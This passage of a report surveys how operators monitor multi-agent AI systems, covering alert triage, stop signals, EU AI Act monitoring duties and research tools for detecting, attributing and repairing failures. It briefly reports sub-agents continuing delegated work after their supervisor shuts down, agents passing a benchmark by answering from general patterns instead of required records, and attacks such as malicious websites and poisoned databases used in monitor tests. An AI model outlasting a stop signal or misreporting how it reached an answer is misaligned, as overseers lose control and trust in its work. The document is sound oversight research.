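Here p is the chance that the alert is real, H is the harm if nobody acts, r is the share of that harm a prompt response would prevent, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. About 15% of the first detector's alerts are real. If a fraud would cost $400 and a response within the hour would prevent 80% of the loss, the alert is worth 0.15 × 0.8 × $400 = $48, far more than a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If the alert waits 13 days and a response can then prevent only 5% of the loss, it is worth $3, even if it is correct. When there are more worthwhile alerts than staff can read, they should start with the ones where p × r × H is largest, although these estimates will often be guesses.

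The person who receives an alert also needs the power to act on it. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools, undoing actions that have not yet taken effect, and switching to manual work as options. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but could not stop it from her phone, and OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an address that staff checked once a day. Operators need to test how alerts are delivered, and whether the recipient can act on them, before an emergency.

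Sub-agents can keep working on delegated tasks after their supervisor shuts down. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend passing the stop signal down to them and giving each a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

The company must also decide what happens if nobody responds to an alert. Waiting is a reasonable default for a small refund, because an overnight hold is only an inconvenience. Leaving a suspected thief with access to an account is more dangerous, so the system might lock the account until a person can look at it. If alerts keep going unanswered, Reid and colleagues would have the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

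IHI describes health organisations that share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This brings the right knowledge together, but somebody still has to be on call, because three people who can each assume that another has seen an alert may respond more slowly than one person assigned to it.

### Cost, privacy and too many alerts

Signals that are each reasonable can together produce more alerts than staff can read. Suppose the desk runs eight checks on each of 10,000 messages a day, and each check wrongly flags 1% of them. If the false alarms are independent, about 7.7% of messages (1 − 0.99⁸) will trigger at least one. Staff who can read 200 alerts a day would receive about 770 false ones. Most signals therefore belong in a daily or weekly report, and an alert should interrupt somebody only when a quick response could change the result.

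Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. To save money, a company can wait until each case ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. It can then keep every case with an escalation, a reversal or a repeat contact, and a random sample of the rest for audits. This works better than keeping a random 1% of all traces, which on a typical day would include only one of the desk's 100 urgent cases. The company still has to store every trace for a while, and deleting them too soon would lose cases in which the customer discovers the problem weeks later.

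Spending on monitoring is easy to postpone. Srikumar's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* argues that monitoring is for the failures people can't predict, since limits on agents protect against the predictable ones, and that it always costs more to build after a breach. That cost comparison comes from cybersecurity. A small company whose agent can only answer questions may still reasonably decide that simple logs and occasional audits are enough.

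Privacy is harder to protect because the shared identifier creates much of the risk. It links a customer's complaint, payments and later messages, which makes the trace useful to both investigators and thieves. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify a person, so removing the customer's name may not be enough. Replacing card numbers with placeholders, restricting who can open full conversations and deleting old records all reduce the risk, but each can also remove something an investigator later needs. Using the same placeholder each time a card appears would at least let staff see that two refunds went to one account.

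### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Where relevant, this monitoring "shall include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The Commission's *Recital 155* page, which gives the reasoning behind the article, extends this analysis to "other devices and software", so it would cover ordinary software like the refund tool.

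Article 72 does not mention interactions with people or cases that never reach a reviewer. A provider could treat both as part of performance, but the article specifies no measures for them. The provider may also depend on its customers for the data. A firm that sells a sorting model might see only messages and labels, while the support desk using the model has the records of refunds and reviewer decisions. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could fill in some of these details.

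It is less clear when the monitoring duty takes practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly treats monitoring as already compulsory for one group of regulated products.

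But the monitoring required by Article 72 has to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that go on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So it is hard to see what Article 72 obliges most providers to do today, whatever its formal starting date. A desk that refunds subscriptions would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

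In the United States, NIST's March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues collects problems raised in three workshops and 87 papers, but sets no requirements. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

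Private standards can be more specific. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. A support desk could meet that requirement by keeping a complete log of the fraud case, even if nobody read it.

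## How well automatic monitors find failures between agents

Once a company keeps joined records of its agents' work, software can search them for failures that no single agent's monitor would catch. This involves three tasks that need separate scores: detecting that a run is going wrong, attributing the failure to an agent and a step, and repairing it while there is still time.

| Job | Score | Meaning |
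|---|---|---|
| Detection | Precision | Share of flagged runs that really failed |
| Detection | Recall | Share of failed runs that the monitor flagged |
| Detection | False positive rate | Share of healthy runs that the monitor flagged |
| Attribution | Agent accuracy | Share of failures where the software names the right agent |
| Attribution | Step accuracy | Share of failures where it names the exact step |
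| Repair | Recovery rate | Share of detected failures that end in success after an intervention |

Recall is another name for sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve than step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that software can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If three agents take ten turns each, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in 30 chance of naming the right step.

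### Simple ratios, updated during the run

Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, describe a monitor developed at IBM that works while the agents are still running. It receives a stream of messages and tool calls and keeps recalculating a set of simple measures, including these:

| Measure | Calculation | What a bad value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop index | Repeat calls to agents ÷ all calls to agents | Agents are passing work in a circle |
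| Number of steps | Agent calls + tool calls, compared with the longest 5% of runs | The run may never end |
| Unnecessary path ratio | (Repeat agent calls + failed tool calls) ÷ all calls | Agents are wasting work |
| Delegation efficiency | Tasks that agents finish successfully ÷ tasks delegated | Information is getting lost between agents |
| Tool failure rate | Failed calls ÷ finished calls to one tool | The tool is faulty |

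If a case passes through the support desk's billing, security and refund agents twice, three of the six calls are repeats, so the agent loop index is 0.5.

If a measure stays beyond its limit for several checks in a row, a language model reads the recent messages and suggests which agent or tool is responsible. The system then decides whether to intervene. Before an agent's next call, it can add advice to the agent's prompt, such as to use a different tool or recover a missing fact. It can also authorise a retry, but it cannot interrupt a reply that a model is already writing.

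The loop index would reveal the circulating case, but probably none of these measures would reveal that the summary left out the unknown purchase. Delegation efficiency would be perfect because the summary arrived and the reviewer closed the case. Chintada and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not check the quality of the work.

ResonAct was tested on a ten-agent sales system and on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate everyday apps. The sales system received 600 requests, about 60% of them designed to provoke failures. The agents ran on two small models, Granite-8B and Qwen3-8B.

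| System and model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Granite | 76% | 69% | 54% | 71% |
| Sales, Qwen | 72% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| AppWorld, Granite | 83% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 71% | 100% | 42% | 50% |

(The last column follows from the other three.)

Most runs in three of the four tests carried a failure label, so a monitor that flagged everything would have nearly matched the precision of 71% to 83%. Precision would be much lower in a service where failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 support cases fail and the first row's rates still hold, the monitor will flag 35 of them along with 511 healthy cases, so about 6% of its alerts will be real.

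The task completion rate is a better measure of ResonAct's value. It rose from 73.7% to 83.7% on the sales system with Qwen and from 80.8% to 88.0% with Granite. On AppWorld it rose by about five points with each model, from only 11.3% and 2.0%.

The reported recovery rates, from 10% to 47%, are harder to interpret because, in one test, "recovery" seems to include runs that did not solve the task. For AppWorld with Granite, the detection figures are consistent with 168 runs, 131 of them labelled as failures. A 32% recovery rate would then mean 42 recovered runs, but the system completed only 7.1% of its tasks, or 12 of 168.

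### A model of normal behaviour

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, rather than setting limits for each measure. The network compresses a run's record and tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct normal runs well, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened. The record covers the whole system, including the text that agents produce and how long each agent takes.

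When LumiMAS detects an anomaly, one language-model agent classifies the problem, and another searches the trace for the first agent that caused it. The classifier can also dismiss false alarms, and doing so cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average.

Before that filtering, LumiMAS averaged 75% precision, 77% recall and a 27% false positive rate. Half of the test runs contained failures, so flagging every run would have given 50% precision. LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest detector based on a language model took more than eight seconds. LumiMAS is therefore fast enough to check a run before its next action, although explaining an alert takes longer.

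Those averages combine very different results. LumiMAS's combined detector was 94% accurate when a malicious website got an agent to follow links repeatedly, which makes a run noticeably longer. Its accuracy was only 48%, worse than a coin toss, when an attacker put false information in the database that agents consulted. A version that used only the agents' text reached 72% on that attack, so adding measures of timing and activity made detection worse there.

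Five of the seven failures in the test were deliberate attacks, and the other two were invented facts and biased answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that LumiMAS can detect ordinary coordination breakdowns. Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS does not directly model failures to check finished work. It must be trained separately for each application and retrained after changes such as replacing a tool.

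### The agent and step at fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made failure attribution measurable by creating the Who&When dataset. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 agent teams. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and its "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

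t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

Here τ is the recorded run, τₜ is the same run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

The best early methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in 14.2%. GPT-4o identified the agent more accurately when it read the whole log at once, but it usually identified the step more accurately when it read one step at a time. On the shorter runs, reading the whole log found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing.

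These results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset and its definition.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a counterfactual replay could find the decisive error. A team of agents had to identify the region with the highest infant-formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024, and wrongly answered "North". An agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but this became apparent only from evidence at step 11. A small model that read the trace attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6.

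A replay would test both explanations:

1. Keep steps 1 to 5 as recorded, correct the code at step 6 and let the agents continue. They still have the wrong file, so they should still get the wrong answer.
2. Keep step 1, replace the file at step 2 with the right one and let the agents continue. If they now name the right region, correcting step 2 is enough to rescue the run.
3. Correct step 1 instead. If the team still fails, step 2 is the earliest decisive error.

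AgenTracer automates this search. A language model that is given the right answer proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the software reruns the steps that follow until one correction leads to success. AgenTracer also damages a step in successful runs. If the run then fails, the damaged step is labelled as the error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used more than 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways to train a small model that finds the error by reading a trace, without rerunning anything.

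Replays can identify the wrong step as the error because agents sometimes succeed by luck. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and rerunning from any earlier step has a 10% chance of success even if the correction is irrelevant. The chance that none of the nine earlier replays succeeds is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the search would stop too early 61% of the time. AgenTracer's published procedure tries each correction once. Repeating each replay several times, with and without the correction, would expose many of these lucky successes but take more compute.

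### Attribution on long runs

Newer methods are much better at finding the exact step, at least in short runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from a run's final answer and traces it backwards through handoffs and through details that recur in different agents' messages, such as an unusual number. It then gives a language model a brief outline of the whole run and detailed records of the linked steps, with repeated text replaced by references and very long passages cut short.

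They also tested CoLFA on a harder dataset from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps, and the decisive error typically occurs 48 steps before the end.

| Dataset | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best early methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | AgenTracer | about 69% | about 36% |
| Who&When | CoLFA | 65–70% | 45–47% |
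| LongRCA Bench | CoLFA | about 52% | 22–24% |

(The AgenTracer figures combine its results on the dataset's two parts.)

For the results in the table, AgenTracer and CoLFA were given the correct answer to each Who&When task. The early figures average tests with and without that answer. A monitor on a live service usually does not have the correct answer. CoLFA did not have it on LongRCA Bench either, so its lower scores there may be due to missing answers as well as longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method scored about the same, finding the right step in 24.1% of runs.

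With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA found the right step in 46.2% of Who&When runs, which was within the range it achieved with two cheaper models. On LongRCA Bench, its answer was within five steps of the labelled error only about a third of the time, and on average it was about 35 steps away. An engineer could use the answer to decide where to start reading, but would often have to read much further.

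### Telling the diagnoser how agents connect

The same symptom can have different causes depending on who could see which messages. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents were building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked that the tool support interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files, but the tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The last exchange looked reasonable by itself. But all the agents shared one pool of messages, so the tester had access to the request and ignored it.

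MAScope, a system by Liu, Pan and colleagues, first determines whether agents pass work down a line, report to a central agent, communicate as equals or share a message pool. It then gives this information to a language model to identify which of MAST's 14 failure modes occurred, but it does not name the agent or step at fault.

The researchers scored the diagnoses with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score across failure modes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. For the figures below, they gave the models the true connections.

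| Runs | Model | Trace only | Trace and information about connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | GPT-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| MAST | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Deliberately broken | GPT-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Deliberately broken | GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

GPT-mini scored almost as well on the MAST runs (0.346) when MAScope had to infer the connections from the trace. A company whose agents stay connected in the same way could infer those connections once and then use the cheaper model. Liu, Pan and colleagues estimate that this would cost about 6% as much as having GPT-5.4 diagnose 1,000 runs.

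It is less clear that knowing the connections caused the large gain. MAScope also gives the model the frequency of each failure mode in earlier runs with the same arrangement. In the MAST data, each framework has only one arrangement, so describing a run as a "shared message pool" in effect identifies it as MetaGPT and supplies MetaGPT's usual failures. On the deliberately broken runs, which covered other frameworks, GPT-mini's gain was much smaller, although GPT-5.4's was slightly larger.

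### Repairing a run or starting again

Luan and colleagues compared diagnosing a failure with running the task again on their 536 failed web tasks. For a targeted repair, a language model and a set of rules checked each step for symptoms such as a broken instruction or repeated work. When a step looked suspicious, the software used recorded replies from models and tools to restore the run to that point, advised the agent about the symptom, and let it continue live.

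| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step with specific advice | 1 | 20.1% |

One targeted repair rescued almost three times as many failed runs as restarting them up to three times, though four in five failures remained. This is good evidence that diagnosis can help even if it does not always find the true cause. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing a better step and how much came from giving better advice.

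Some successful reruns had not fixed the problem either. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In a rerun, they answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted, although they said they had relied on general historical patterns instead of the required records.

Restarting can also ruin a run that was going well. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once. A monitor that restarted every flagged run could do considerable damage on tasks like these if it wrongly flagged half of the healthy runs. The targeted method was tested only on failed runs, so the test does not show how often it would disrupt healthy ones.

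This comparison also raises the question of whether ResonAct does better than plain retries. On the sales system with Granite, it increased the number of completed tasks by 43, and 43 of the 44 main retries it started succeeded. Chintada and colleagues compared ResonAct with the same system without it, but not with one that simply tried again. Plain retries do little for difficult web tasks, but they might have been enough to complete many of the sales requests.

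Restoring a run is also harder outside a benchmark, because replaying the refund tool's recorded reply does not return money that has already left the account.

### Disputed steps and shared causes

All the attribution scores depend on labels that people find hard to agree on. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose the same faulty step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Some of the software's answers that were marked wrong may therefore be defensible, but this much disagreement cannot explain why it misses the labelled step in more than three quarters of long runs.

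*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure may also have more than one decisive error. In the support desk's fraud case, the fraud would have come to light if the agent had written a complete summary or if the reviewer had looked at the customer's messages. Under the Who&When rule, the agent is at fault because it acted first. But the company might do better to change the review screen, since that would also protect customers from other bad summaries.

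Datasets differ in which errors software must find. According to *DCFA* (2026), the target in some is the decisive error, in others mistakes that set off further mistakes, and in others every error in the run. *ASCon* (2026) allows its answer to include several faulty agents and steps. Wang, Pei and colleagues note that bad planning across a system often cannot be traced to one faulty agent.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead divide responsibility for the risk among the agents' actions. They use the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a result among the players who produced it. They replace different combinations of actions with safe ones, rerun the simulation and measure how much each action adds to the risk on average.

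A safe rule in either of the two booksellers' pricing programs prevents the whole problem, so each program receives half the responsibility. The method soon requires a lot of computation, because even four agents acting five times each produce about a million combinations, so Tang, Mei and colleagues estimate the values from a sample. They applied the method to simulated economies, markets and social networks, where experts can specify a safe action and the simulation can be restarted.

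### From broken benchmarks to live services

Deliberately broken runs are useful because researchers know where the fault is, but these faults may be easier to find than natural ones. For example, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept a broken run only if the fault had clearly lowered a score measuring the system's health. A run in which a summary leaves out a fact might not pass that filter, and the support desk most needs help with this kind of failure.

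Most of the natural failures also come from benchmarks, where researchers can check the final answer. ResonAct has come closer to everyday use, as IBM has connected it to watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for companies' agents, as a technical preview. Beforehand, the researchers reviewed 904 support issues from the platform and judged that about 160 involved problems ResonAct was meant to address, including loops, failing tools and lost context.

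The preview detects problems but does not repair them. It calculates only two measures, the agent loop index and each tool's failure rate, so it cannot yet detect lost context. Chintada and colleagues plan to test repairs with pilot customers. They give no precision or recall for the preview's alerts.
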